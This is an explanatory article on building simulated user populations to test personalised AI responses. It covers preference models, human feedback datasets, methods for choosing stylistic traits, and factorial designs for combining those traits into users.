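# Simulated user populations for studying stylistic preferences and personalised AI responses

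## What a simulated user population is and why researchers build one

A simulated user population is a set of artificial users that researchers use in place of people to test whether an AI system can adapt its answers to individuals. Researchers decide in advance what each simulated user prefers and record it as a short description ("prefers concise and formal answers") or as a formula. The simulated user then chooses between AI responses or scores them. The preferences concern stylistic traits, such as how long, formal or warm a response should be. Each trait has two opposite poles, such as verbose and concise. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a new way to fit personalised models and evaluates it on three artificial populations of 2, 4 and 120 users.

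For example, a simulated user who prefers concise, formal responses might compare two answers to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" One reads, "After baking, the starch in the crumb recrystallises, which makes the texture firm." The other begins "Ooh, great question!" and explains the same chemistry in three cheerful paragraphs. The user chooses the first, and the two responses and the recorded choice form a preference pair. A user who prefers verbose, casual responses would choose the second, which would be an equally valid choice.

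The description does not settle every case. If the short response were chatty and the long one formal, each would have only one of the two traits this user prefers. The choice would then depend on how much more one trait matters to the user than the other, which has to be specified with numbers.

### From choices to scores

A preference model, also called a reward model, predicts which response a user will prefer. The usual kind gives every response a score and converts the gap between two scores into a probability, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write it with a separate score function for each user:

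$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred by user } i) = \sigma\big(r_i(x, y_1) - r_i(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r_i$ is user $i$'s score (the "reward"), and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

If the concise, formal user scores the short bread answer 2.0 and the long one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. Over a hundred comparisons like this one, the user should pick the short answer about 82 times and the long one about 18, so the formula allows for inconsistent choices. The chance of picking the higher-scored answer is about 95% when the gap is 3, and each answer is equally likely when the gap is zero. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would predict the same choices.

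Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, ordinarily drop the subscript $i$ and fit a single score function for all users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they pool everyone's comparisons, choose the function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, and train the LLM to score well on it. If a share $p$ of the pooled choices favours the first response, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is ln(p/(1−p)). Pooling the concise, formal user's choices with those of a mirror-image user, who scores the long answer 2.0 and the short one 0.5, produces an even split and a fitted gap of zero, while a 51–49 split gives a gap of 0.04.

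A developer would also get a gap of 0.04 from a population in which hardly anybody cared. The pooled fit cannot distinguish general indifference from two camps with strong, opposite tastes, because it keeps the average opinion and discards the variance between people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) show the consequences for the 51–49 case in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while one that mixes the answers in proportion leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

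They also describe the loss as a game. A player picks a response, a randomly drawn user judges it, and the player scores if the user approves. With equal numbers of the two bread users, a player who must choose before seeing the user can expect to succeed half the time, compared with 82% for a player who sees the user first. That difference is the most personalisation could gain here, and it disappears when everyone agrees. In that case, as Barreto and colleagues show, a model that can tell users apart will generally need more training examples to reach the same error as one that can't. So whether personalisation is worth the extra training data depends on how much people disagree.

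### Style, content, and the user as reader

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) divides personalisation into content (what the system responds with, including opinions and recommendations) and presentation (how it responds, including formatting and verbosity). A user's choice between two responses does not show whether content or presentation decided it. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers about bread may like brevity, or may have spotted an error in the longer one. A researcher who controls both responses can keep the content the same and vary only the presentation, which removes much of the ambiguity.

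Imitating a person's writing is a different problem from personalising the responses they read. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) point out in *APM* that benchmarks such as LaMP measure how closely a model reproduces texts that a user wrote. But somebody who types terse questions in lower case may want three full paragraphs back, and no text by that person exists to compare the reply with. Anyone can check whether a recipe respects a nut allergy, but only the reader can judge whether its wording is too stiff. Testing therefore needs real or artificial readers to judge the responses.

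### Why people's choices are hard to use

Preference data can be arranged in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. A researcher can see directly that two users differ only in columns that both have filled in, but most human datasets have one entry per column.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the most natural choice of dataset for research on personalisation, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 LLMs. Each participant filled in a survey and then aimed to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two touching on personal values and two on a controversial topic. The participant wrote the opening prompt, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the interface stored as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated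 model then continued the conversation, offering two responses per turn.

This material is useful because every rating is tied to a known individual, but nearly everyone rated different text. If one participant favours a brief reply about abortion and another a long one about recipes, their tastes may differ, or the difference may be entirely due to topic. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that free choice of dialogue complicates controlled experiments. They did find small clusters of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which 7 religious and 7 irreligious participants had asked. Preferences still differed between people within these clusters, so topic does not explain all the disagreement.

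A further obstacle to studying style is that Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not confound the ratings. This was sensible for a study of values, but it removes most of the variation needed to study whether people prefer concise or verbose replies.

Shenfeld and colleagues use a method that factors the user-by-pair table into a few shared score functions and a set of weights for each user. PRISM had too little overlap between users for this, so they added 50 synthetic judgements per prompt. They write that most available datasets lack feedback from several users on the same pair, which makes the learning problem ill-posed.

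Not every method needs the overlap. The training data that Barreto and colleagues describe include no information about raters beyond an identifier, and Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark from 723 PRISM participants' own pairs, though they had little data per person, with a median of 22 pairs after filtering. Overlap matters most for measuring disagreement or attributing it to a particular trait.

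In some human datasets, several people judge the same items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, in which at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses as training data, has four annotations for each of 10,461 response pairs. Four judges are enough to establish that a pair divides opinion, but not to show how a preference for formality combines with one for brevity across a population.

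Zhang and colleagues also found that overlap doesn't help if the responses are too alike. Candidates sampled in the ordinary way from 21 LLMs leaned towards the same few values, and models fine-tuned on them barely moved from their default behaviour. When a single model generated deliberately diverse candidates, the tuned models' win rates (the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred their responses to the original model's) rose from near chance to around 70–90%. The experiment concerned values, but the same reasoning applies to style, because people can't show a preference for formality if every option is casual.

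### What simulation offers

A simulated population fills the whole table. Every user can judge every pair, and the researcher chooses the pairs.

Simulating users is also cheap. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, an early simulator of human feedback, on GPT-4 and other OpenAI models of the time. They put the cost of 1,000 simulated judgements at $6, a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or roughly £15,750 for 1,500 people before other expenses. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour.

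Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. Collecting more comparisons from each rater shrinks the bound only up to a point, and bringing it down to zero requires more raters. Simulation makes extra raters almost free. However, the proof assumes that the raters come from the population of interest, so adding simulated users brings a model closer to the simulated population but not to real people.

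The more distinctive advantage is that researchers know the simulated users' true preferences. After training on simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main dimensions their model had learned. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to traits the team had built into the users. Researchers can't run this check on human data because they don't have a list of the traits that produced it.

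Simulated users also make studies easier to repeat. Balog and Zhai (2024) observe in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that studies with real users are generally not reproducible, since even the same person behaves differently the second time, having learned from the first. With simulated users, a researcher can test a new method next year under the same conditions as the old one, provided they have kept the prompts and still have access to the model.

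### Three uses, three standards of evidence

How realistic such a population must be depends on what a researcher wants from it.

Debugging requires the least realism from simulated users. If a method is supposed to learn a user's taste from ten choices, and it predicts that a user who consistently prefers concise answers will enjoy long ones, something is broken. The users only have to hold their assigned preferences steadily enough that a failure can be attributed to the method, so they don't need to resemble real people. A pass shows that the method can find this kind of pattern when it exists.

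A researcher who uses simulated users to rank methods needs evidence that human judges would produce the same order. Balog and Zhai call relative comparison a weaker requirement than measuring a system's actual utility. Dubois and colleagues report encouraging evidence in AlpacaFarm, where they compared eleven methods, once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. The correlation fell to 0.94 when they left out the models they had not trained themselves.

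In the same study, a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, almost exactly as often as humans agreed with each other (66%). It still led to qualitatively different results about over-optimisation, the point at which further training against a reward model stops improving responses. The simulator behaved like the human pipeline only after the team varied the annotators and flipped a quarter of the choices at random, so agreement on individual choices was not enough. Because these annotators represented a general crowd, the 0.98 is not evidence of how well simulation ranks *personalised* methods. Balog and Zhai also recount cases from search engine research in which systems won in automatic evaluation and then failed to help real users.

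Using a simulated population to describe real people requires the strongest evidence. Researchers cannot conclude that "most users want shorter answers" from a population whose designer decided how many do, as in the 84 evenly constructed users of Shenfeld and colleagues. Matching demographics is only a limited help. *PERSONA* (2024) draws its synthetic personas from US census microdata, which fixes the mix of backgrounds, but a language model still supplies what each persona likes. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 persona studies, found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

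In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. Simulated respondents can help a researcher decide what to test on people. For confirmatory research, however, matching past human results does not guarantee that simulated responses are free of systematic bias. In one comparison they cite, covering 156 published experiments, LLMs reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had *not* been significant in humans. Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which combines a human sample with a larger simulated one and corrects for the discrepancy between them, under assumptions that the researcher must state and defend.

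To build a simulated population, researchers choose traits and combine their poles into users. They use a rule or a prompted language model to produce each user's choices, then check that those choices match the assigned preferences. Finally, they test preference models and personalised responses on the users. Any claim that reaches beyond the simulation also requires a comparison with people.

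## Choosing the stylistic traits

The list of traits limits what a simulated population can test. If simulated users differ only in the length and formality they prefer, a system that ignores preferences about bullet points will score as well as one that follows them. Some researchers write the list themselves, and others extract it from a large body of text. Researchers can check either kind of list against recent studies of human choices.

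### Lists written by hand

Shenfeld and colleagues listed seven traits, each with two opposite poles. In 2025, they simulated users with GPT-4o and gave it only the names of the poles, so the words in this table are the entire definition of each trait.

| Trait | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | confident | uncertain |
| Elicitation | engaging | unengaging |
| Enthusiasm | enthusiastic | demure |
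| Formality | formal | informal |
| Humour | humorous | serious |
| Length | verbose | concise |
| Politeness | polite | rude |

A list like this takes little effort to write, and anyone can quickly see what a given user is supposed to want. But writing it doesn't show whether two of the traits overlap or whether an important one is missing.

*Mapping Personas to Text Transformations*, presented by Sillano, De Russis and colleagues at a workshop in April 2026, proposes a stricter way to build a list of traits by hand. They started from published persona models and kept only the dimensions they could tie to a concrete edit. For example, a reader's domain knowledge determines whether "myocardial infarction" becomes "heart attack". They left out beliefs and personal background because the corresponding edits are not yet well defined, and they say the mappings they kept still need testing with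 real users.

Their rule is also useful for stylistic traits. A designer can make a confident response uncertain by adding hedges, but it is much less clear which edit makes a response "unengaging". Without an agreed edit, the model that writes the responses and the model that judges them may interpret the word differently.

### Selecting traits from a body of text

For the APM benchmark (May 2026), Spohn and colleagues needed a list of user attributes, which describe how a person writes prompts, and a list of response principles, which describe how a reply is written. A hidden mapping later connects the two. Language models proposed far more candidates than the team needed. The team removed near-duplicates and anything unrelated to style, and used statistics to shorten the lists.

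This left 97 attributes and 112 principles. An LLM judge scored 10,000 prompts on every attribute and 10,000 responses on every principle, about 2.1 million scores in all. The texts came from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The scores form two tables, with one row per text and one column per candidate trait.

The first step removes traits that hardly vary. For each column, the team computed the Shannon entropy, a measure of how widely the scores are spread:

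$$H = -\sum_s p_s \log_2 p_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of texts that received score $s$. If the judge gives 90% of texts a 9 and the rest an 8, the entropy is 0.47. If half the texts get one score and the rest are split evenly between two others, the entropy is exactly 1.5, which was the cutoff. The filter kept 67 attributes and 88 principles. "Anxious" narrowly passed, with an entropy of 1.54 and an average score of 1.64 out of 10, because few UltraChat prompts sound anxious.

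However, high entropy does not prove that a trait is real. A judge that picked scores from 1 to 10 at random would reach the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits, so this filter removes traits whose scores barely vary but not traits whose scores are noisy.

The next step is to reduce redundancy, because many of the surviving traits measure nearly the same thing, as "verbose" and "elaborate" do. Principal component analysis uses the correlations between traits to replace them with a smaller number of components, each a weighted mixture of the original traits. The first component accounts for as much of the variation as possible, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each component's eigenvalue measures the variation it accounts for in units of one trait, so a component with an eigenvalue of 5 accounts for as much variation as five original traits.

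Even random numbers produce components, because some columns will correlate by chance. Spohn and colleagues therefore used parallel analysis to limit how many components to keep. They generated 100 tables of random numbers with the same shape as the real one, and counted a component only if its eigenvalue exceeded the 95th percentile of the random ones. This allowed at most 10 components for user attributes and 12 for response principles, which explained 63.2% and 61.9% of the variation in scores, respectively.

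Finally, the components need names. A raw component often correlates moderately with dozens of traits, which makes it hard to describe to a judge. Varimax rotation rotates the components together so that each correlates strongly with a few traits and weakly with the others, without changing the total variation they cover. The correlation between a trait's scores and a component is called a loading. The team used the trait with the highest loading to represent each component, and kept ten of each kind.

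The ten user attributes are verbose, enthusiastic, prescriptive, unpolished, open-ended, transactional, anxious, highly constrained, tech-savvy and hypothetical. The table below lists the ten response principles, each with the size of its loading and the other traits most strongly linked to the same component.

| Principle kept | Loading | Traits that rise with it | Traits that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
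| Emotionally neutral | 0.864 | dry, stoic, clinical | appeals to emotion |
| Elaborate | 0.844 | verbose, depth-oriented, granular | terse |
| Prescriptive | 0.840 | action-oriented, specific recommendations, step-by-step, heavy formatting | – |
| Casual | 0.822 | colloquial, peer-to-peer, conversational, playful | – |
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 0.800 | hedged, cautious, challenges assumptions | confident |
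| Gentle | 0.688 | calming, diplomatic, reassuring, patient | – |
| Assumes no prior knowledge | 0.610 | exhaustive, concrete, simple language | jargon-heavy |
| Persuasive | 0.605 | opinionated, optimistic, appeals to authority | non-judgmental |
| Collaborative | 0.602 | defers to the user, deferential, validating, service-oriented | – |
| Presents multiple perspectives | 0.525 | breadth-oriented, example-driven | commits to one answer, speaks in absolutes |

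The names become less reliable towards the bottom. The squared loading is the share of variance that a trait and its component have in common. It is about 75% for "emotionally neutral" but only 28% for "presents multiple perspectives". "Commits to one answer", with a loading of 0.494 in the opposite direction, would have represented that last component almost as well.

Statistics also limit only the maximum number of traits, and the number chosen within that limit affects the results. In tests with Qwen-3.5-27B, Spohn and colleagues varied the size of both lists together, and their best method's ratio of wins to losses against the non-personalised baseline fell from 4.61 with two traits to 1.79 with ten. Scores from populations with different numbers of traits are therefore not comparable.

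### Faults to look for

Some poles, such as rude and uncertain, appeal to very few people. Yet in the population that Shenfeld and colleagues built, each pole is assigned to 12 of the 84 users, and 33 users want replies that are rude, uncertain or unengaging. An ordinary chatbot's replies don't suit these users, so a personalised system can easily beat it by dropping the politeness. Such a win is weak evidence of how much the system would gain with real people.

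To test whether nearly everyone prefers the same pole of a trait, a researcher can write two versions of the same answers, one for each pole, and ask people with no assigned preference to choose between them. If 95% choose the polite version, the Bradley–Terry score gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and the poles need to be milder. "Courteous" and "blunt" might divide people more evenly.

The prompts in this test should resemble those the simulated users will see, because the appeal of a pole can depend on the topic. "Uncertain", for example, seems a reasonable pole for politics but a bad one for recipes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* In HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. But in PRISM, where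 many conversations concerned contested subjects such as abortion, asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points.

Traits can also be correlated in text, so that a user's choices don't show which of them mattered. Elaborate answers are usually long, and playful UltraChat responses are usually casual. Ordinary sampling will therefore rarely produce the formal, humorous replies that a user might prefer.

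A researcher can check for spillover by rewriting a response along one trait and rescoring it on all the others. In an example from Sillano and colleagues, GPT-5.4 edited a sentence about thermodynamics in five steps, with instructions at each step to change one aspect and leave everything else alone. When told only to split the sentence in two, it also replaced "processes that cannot be undone" with "irreversible processes", which made the vocabulary more technical.

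If the rewrites keep failing, merging the two traits makes sense. A correlation between them in existing text is a weaker reason to merge, because people may want combinations that chatbots seldom produce, such as depth without length.

A stylistic trait is useful only if the judge model can detect it. To choose a judge, Spohn and colleagues asked each candidate model to score how far a response followed a principle and, separately, how far it avoided it. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two scores should add up to about 11, and across many responses they should be strongly negatively correlated. A judge that gives the same response 8 for "casual" and 8 for "avoids being casual" isn't measuring casualness. The team chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, partly for its speed. Researchers can also compare the two scores for each principle separately to find traits the judge has trouble detecting.

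Human readers can also fail to notice a trait. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to coding prompts on seven dimensions, including tone, cognitive load and anthropomorphism, and could declare a tie on any of them. If people mostly report ties on a dimension, a simulated user has little basis for using it to choose between answers.

The hardest problem to fix is a trait that changes quality as well as style. *From Feelings to Metrics* included clarity among its seven dimensions. Clarity is sensible to measure but a poor basis for dividing users, since hardly anyone wants an unclear answer. "Elaborate" is more ambiguous, because a longer answer may contain more correct information.

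Spohn and colleagues showed that a judge can easily confuse general quality with personalisation. They had the 27-billion-parameter and 0.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 answer 100 prompts without any information about a user. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, still rated the smaller model's answers 16% to 30% lower for personalisation, depending on how they worded the criterion. A researcher can run the same comparison on a single trait. If the stronger model consistently scores higher on one pole of the trait, users assigned that pole will tend to favour that model whether or not it has adapted to them.

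Human ratings allow a more direct test. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's ratings of the same responses, then separated out the responses that people had rated as similar in quality. A trait is probably a matter of taste if it still predicts individual choices among these responses, and was probably a proxy for quality if it no longer does.

### Traits derived from human choices

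A trait can pass all these tests even if people don't disagree about it. A hand-written list contains the differences its designer thought of, and the APM procedure finds differences between UltraChat texts. Neither method uses evidence about what individual people chose. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends starting from disagreement between annotators.

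*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) offers a partial solution. Qwen3-32B is given pairs of options, generates reasons to choose each one, and condenses the reasons into named dimensions with a low and a high pole. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, these dimensions predicted held-out choices better than random ones did.

They did not run such an experiment on chatbot responses. For those responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the remaining variation presumably comes from subject matter, so the low figure doesn't discredit the dimensions. But the reasons come from a language model, and for style the method is so far only a more systematic alternative to listing traits by hand.

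Movva and colleagues start from recorded choices between two responses. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, re-expresses this difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair. The team uses GPT-5 to describe each feature in words, based on pairs where the feature is strong. They then use GPT-5-mini to apply the description to new pairs, and discard features whose descriptions don't match the feature's values on those pairs.

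So far the method has found only what the team call measurable preferences, the ways in which the responses differ. To find expressed preferences, the ones that predict what people chose, they fit a regression for each feature. On Community Alignment, which records who made each choice, they let the effect vary between annotators:

$$P(\text{annotator } a \text{ chooses the first response}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a} z_j + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

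Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ the first response has, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Including $\ell$ keeps a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for features that long answers tend to contain. $\beta_j$ is the average effect of feature $j$, and $\tau_j$ measures how much that effect varies between people. $\tau_j$ is more useful for designing simulated users, because nearly everyone agrees on a feature with a large average effect and a small spread, and making half the simulated users prefer the opposite would be unrealistic.

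The preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists had by far the largest spread, with a $\tau$ of 0.42. Most annotators favoured lists, but by the model's estimate 18% preferred paragraphs. The next largest $\tau$, 0.22, was also for a layout preference, whether a request for drafted text should produce prose or an outline.

The seven traits of Shenfeld and colleagues do not include formatting. In APM, "heavy formatting" was one of the 112 candidates and passed the entropy filter. The step that removed redundant traits then merged it into "prescriptive", because the heavily formatted responses in UltraChat tended to be instructions. Yet formatting was the kind of trait that most divided Community Alignment's annotators.

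Human choices also can't show a preference for a trait when the responses differ too little in it. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differed in style, tone and refusal, whereas Community Alignment's differed more in topic and were fairly consistent in style. Community Alignment's annotators could therefore disagree strongly about humour without their choices showing it.

Preferences also reverse between datasets. People tended to favour informal responses on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbot answers, but to disfavour them in PRISM. These effects are correlations, so a feature may predict choices without causing them. Designers who take traits from such an analysis should use data that resembles the intended application and still run the tests for spillover and quality.

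Shenfeld and colleagues tested their system on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Some preferred the personalised answers almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The team suggest that their small set of traits may have included none that mattered to the indifferent group. They had also instructed GPT-4o to keep every answer to a single paragraph, so a volunteer who cared mainly about paragraphs and lists could not show this preference.

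## Combining traits into users with factorial designs

Once researchers have a list of traits, they must decide which combinations of poles to turn into users. A factorial design crosses the levels of several traits, which lets researchers separate the effect of each trait from the effects of the others. Seven traits allow thousands of combinations, and most populations contain only a small part of them. The omitted combinations determine which differences between users researchers can't detect with that population.

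### Two traits and four users

Crossing length with formality gives four users. Suppose a researcher tests a personalised system on each of them and records its win rate against a non-personalised baseline. These figures are invented for illustration:

| | Formal | Informal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Verbose | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Average | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The main effect of a trait is the difference between the average results at its two poles. Here it is 30 points for length (75% against 45%) and 20 points for formality (70% against 50%).

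An interaction means that the effect of one trait depends on another. Formality makes a difference of 10 points among the concise users but 30 points among the verbose ones. By convention, the size of the interaction is half the gap between those two differences, or 10 points. From the main effects alone, the researcher would expect a win rate of 35% for the verbose, informal user, but the system's actual rate is 30%. The four results together give an overall average, two main effects and one interaction.

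If the researcher had tested only the concise, formal user and the verbose, informal one, the win rates would have differed by 50 points. That is the sum of the two main effects, and the researcher couldn't have told how much came from length and how much from formality. Effects that a design cannot separate are called aliased, or confounded. Collecting more judgments from the same two users would make the 50-point estimate more precise but would not separate the effects.

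*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on simulated users with different personalities, has this problem in one experiment. Ten simulated analysts questioned a business analytics agent, and the relevance of its answers ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 across analysts. But each analyst had a different job and asked about a different subject, so personality may have had little to do with the variation. The team acknowledge this and say they did not design the experiment to isolate personality.

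Their second experiment crossed four personalities with five customer-support tasks, covering 19 of the 20 combinations. GPT-5.2 was the agent and GPT-5 mini played the customers. When the task was to fetch recent transactions, an LLM judge failed the conversations with the impatient and aggressive customers but passed the one with the analytical customer. The task was the same, so it can't explain the difference. The personality traits remain aliased, however, because the impatient customer was both very extraverted and very neurotic. Each combination also had only one judged conversation, so the difference could be due to chance.

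### Counting the possible users

The seven traits that Shenfeld and colleagues listed produce 2⁷ = 128 users if every user has a preference on every trait. Many people will care about only some of them, so a designer may want a third level, "unstated". That raises the total to 3⁷ = 2,187.

Another option is to fix the number of active traits, the ones on which a user has an assigned pole. With N traits on the list and k of them active, the number of different users is

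$$\binom{N}{k} \times 2^k$$

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the active traits, and the second is the number of ways to assign a pole to each. Two active traits out of seven give 21 × 4 = 84 users, the population that Shenfeld and colleagues built.

| Active traits | Users with 7 traits | Users with 10 traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 14 | 20 |
| Two | 84 | 180 |
| Three | 280 | 960 |
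| All | 128 | 1,024 |
| Any number | 2,187 | 59,049 |

One reason to stop at two traits per user is the number of model calls. Each of the 84 users judged 100 response pairs, and GPT-4o saw every pair in both orders, which took 16,800 calls. All 2,187 possible users would have taken 437,400. *Personalized Soups* (2023), which merged the weights of models trained on different preferences, had already used a small crossed population.

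Shenfeld and colleagues write in the main text that each user has "two randomly sampled traits", but in the appendix that the 84 users correspond to all combinations. The appendix description fits the number of users better, because 84 random draws would produce only about 53 different users on average, and it would take about 420 draws on average to obtain every combination.

The right-hand column of the table applies to the APM benchmark, for which Spohn and colleagues kept ten user attributes. By default, each user has one active attribute, which gives 20 types of user. The team also tested two active attributes, which gives 180 types. The default population has 4,000 training users and 1,000 test users, so each of the 20 types has about 200 users in the training set and 50 in the test set. Users of the same type have the same assigned attribute but have written different prompts.

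### What the 84 users can show

Each pole belongs to 12 users, because it can be combined with either pole of each of the other six traits. To estimate the main effect of formality, a researcher can compare the 12 formal users with the 12 informal ones, whose other active traits match. The remaining 60 users have no stated preference about formality.

The population also divides into 21 groups of four users, one for each pair of traits. Each group is a complete two-trait design like the one above, so it yields a mean, two trait effects and an interaction. The whole population therefore yields 21 means, 42 trait effects and 21 two-way interactions, or 84 quantities from 84 users.

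The 42 trait effects are six estimates for each of the seven traits, since each trait appears alongside six others. The average of the six is the trait's main effect, and their spread can show how much the effect depends on the other trait. If formality changes a system's win rate by 20 points when the user also cares about length, but by 2 points when the user also cares about humour, the main effect describes neither case well.

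Estimating 84 quantities from 84 results leaves no spare results for measuring chance error. A researcher can use the variation in each user's result across the 100 response pairs to help measure it.

No user has three active traits, so a researcher can't detect a three-way interaction. Suppose a system can follow any two stylistic preferences but drops one when given three. A user who wanted concise, formal and humorous replies might get concise, formal ones without jokes. The system would still satisfy all 84 users, so the fault would stay hidden until somebody tested it on some of the 280 possible users with three active traits.

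The population also lacks users with one active trait or none. A researcher can compare users who care about formality with users who care about length, but can't measure the effect of adding either preference to a user who has stated none. Including the 14 single-trait users and one user without preferences would fill this gap and bring the total to only 99.

Even for the traits it covers, the table of users and response pairs is weak in places. Shenfeld and colleagues also used pairs of traits to write the responses, so one response might be long and formal and the other engaging and confident. Of the 84 users, 24 have both of their active traits among these four traits, 48 have only one, and 12 have neither. A user who wants humorous and polite replies is one of those 12, and their choice will depend on how the judge model handles traits that nobody specified.

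The design also affects what a test on held-out users measures. Shenfeld and colleagues hold out about a fifth of the population, or roughly 17 users. A held-out user might prefer verbose, formal responses, a combination absent from the training data. But some training users prefer verbose responses and others prefer formal ones, so the test measures whether the preference model can recombine preferences it was trained on. To test the model on a new preference, a researcher could hold out all 24 users for whom formality is active.

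### Designs with fewer users

A fractional factorial design gives every user a pole on all seven traits but includes only a selected subset of the 128 possible users. This aliases some effects, so they can't be estimated separately.

The smallest such design for seven traits has eight users. To build it, write each pole as + or −, with + for verbose, formal, humorous, polite, enthusiastic, confident and engaging. Cross length (L), formality (F) and humour (H) in full, then set the other four traits by multiplying the signs:

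| User | L | F | H | Politeness (L×F) | Enthusiasm (L×H) | Confidence (F×H) | Elicitation (L×F×H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 3 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 6 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 8 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |

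Each pole appears in four users, and any two poles of different traits appear together in exactly two, so the main effects are not aliased with each other. However, they are aliased with interactions. For example, the polite users are exactly those who are either verbose and formal or concise and informal. If a system did well for these combinations of length and formality, the result would look like an effect of politeness.

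Larger fractions remove some of this ambiguity:

| Users | Main effects | Two-way interactions | Three-way interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Each aliased with three two-way interactions | Aliased with main effects and each other | Aliased with the overall average or main effects |
| 16 | Separate from two-way but not from three-way interactions | Aliased with each other in groups of three | Aliased with main effects or each other |
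| 64 | Aliased only with six-way interactions | Aliased only with five-way interactions | Aliased with four-way interactions |
| 128 | Separate | Separate | Separate |

The 16-user design fully crosses length, formality, humour and politeness (P). It then sets elicitation to L×F×H, enthusiasm to F×H×P and confidence to L×H×P. The length-formality interaction is therefore aliased with the humour-elicitation and enthusiasm-confidence interactions. If their combined effect is large, at least one of the three must matter, but the researcher needs more users to find out which one.

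For 64 users, the researcher crosses six traits and sets the seventh to the product of their signs. This separates all the main effects and two-way interactions if interactions among five or more traits are negligible, which is usually reasonable to assume. The researcher can also estimate three-way interactions if four-way ones are small.

In theory, this design estimates each main effect more precisely than the population of 84, with fewer users. It compares 32 users with 32 others for each effect, instead of 12 with 12. If individual results are equally noisy in both designs, the standard error is about 39% smaller.

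The drawback of the 64-user design is that every description contains seven preferences. One user wants verbose, formal, humorous, unengaging, rude, demure and uncertain replies. Few responses will satisfy such a user, and the judge model is not told which of the seven preferences matters most. A preference that clearly affects choices when it is one of two may have little influence when it is one of seven. Researchers should therefore run a pilot before choosing this design, to check that the judge model can follow such long descriptions.

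The 8-user design suits early debugging, when a researcher mainly wants to know whether any trait causes a large failure. It is a poor basis for claims about particular traits, because two-way interactions between style preferences are quite plausible. For instance, humour may be easy to add to an informal reply but hard to add to a formal one.

### Sampled users and real profiles

Researchers can also draw combinations at random instead of choosing them systematically. Barreto and colleagues did this with 13 features that a program can compute, such as average sentence length and the proportion of adverbs. Each user either likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 types of user. By default, the team drew 60 users for training and another 500 for testing.

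A single number, p, controlled the variety of preferences. It was the probability that a user liked any given feature. Two randomly drawn users disagree about a feature with probability 2p(1−p), which is 50% when p is 0.5, 42% at the default of 0.7, and 22% when p is 0.875. A full factorial design always splits users evenly on each feature, so it can't show how a method performs when most users agree.

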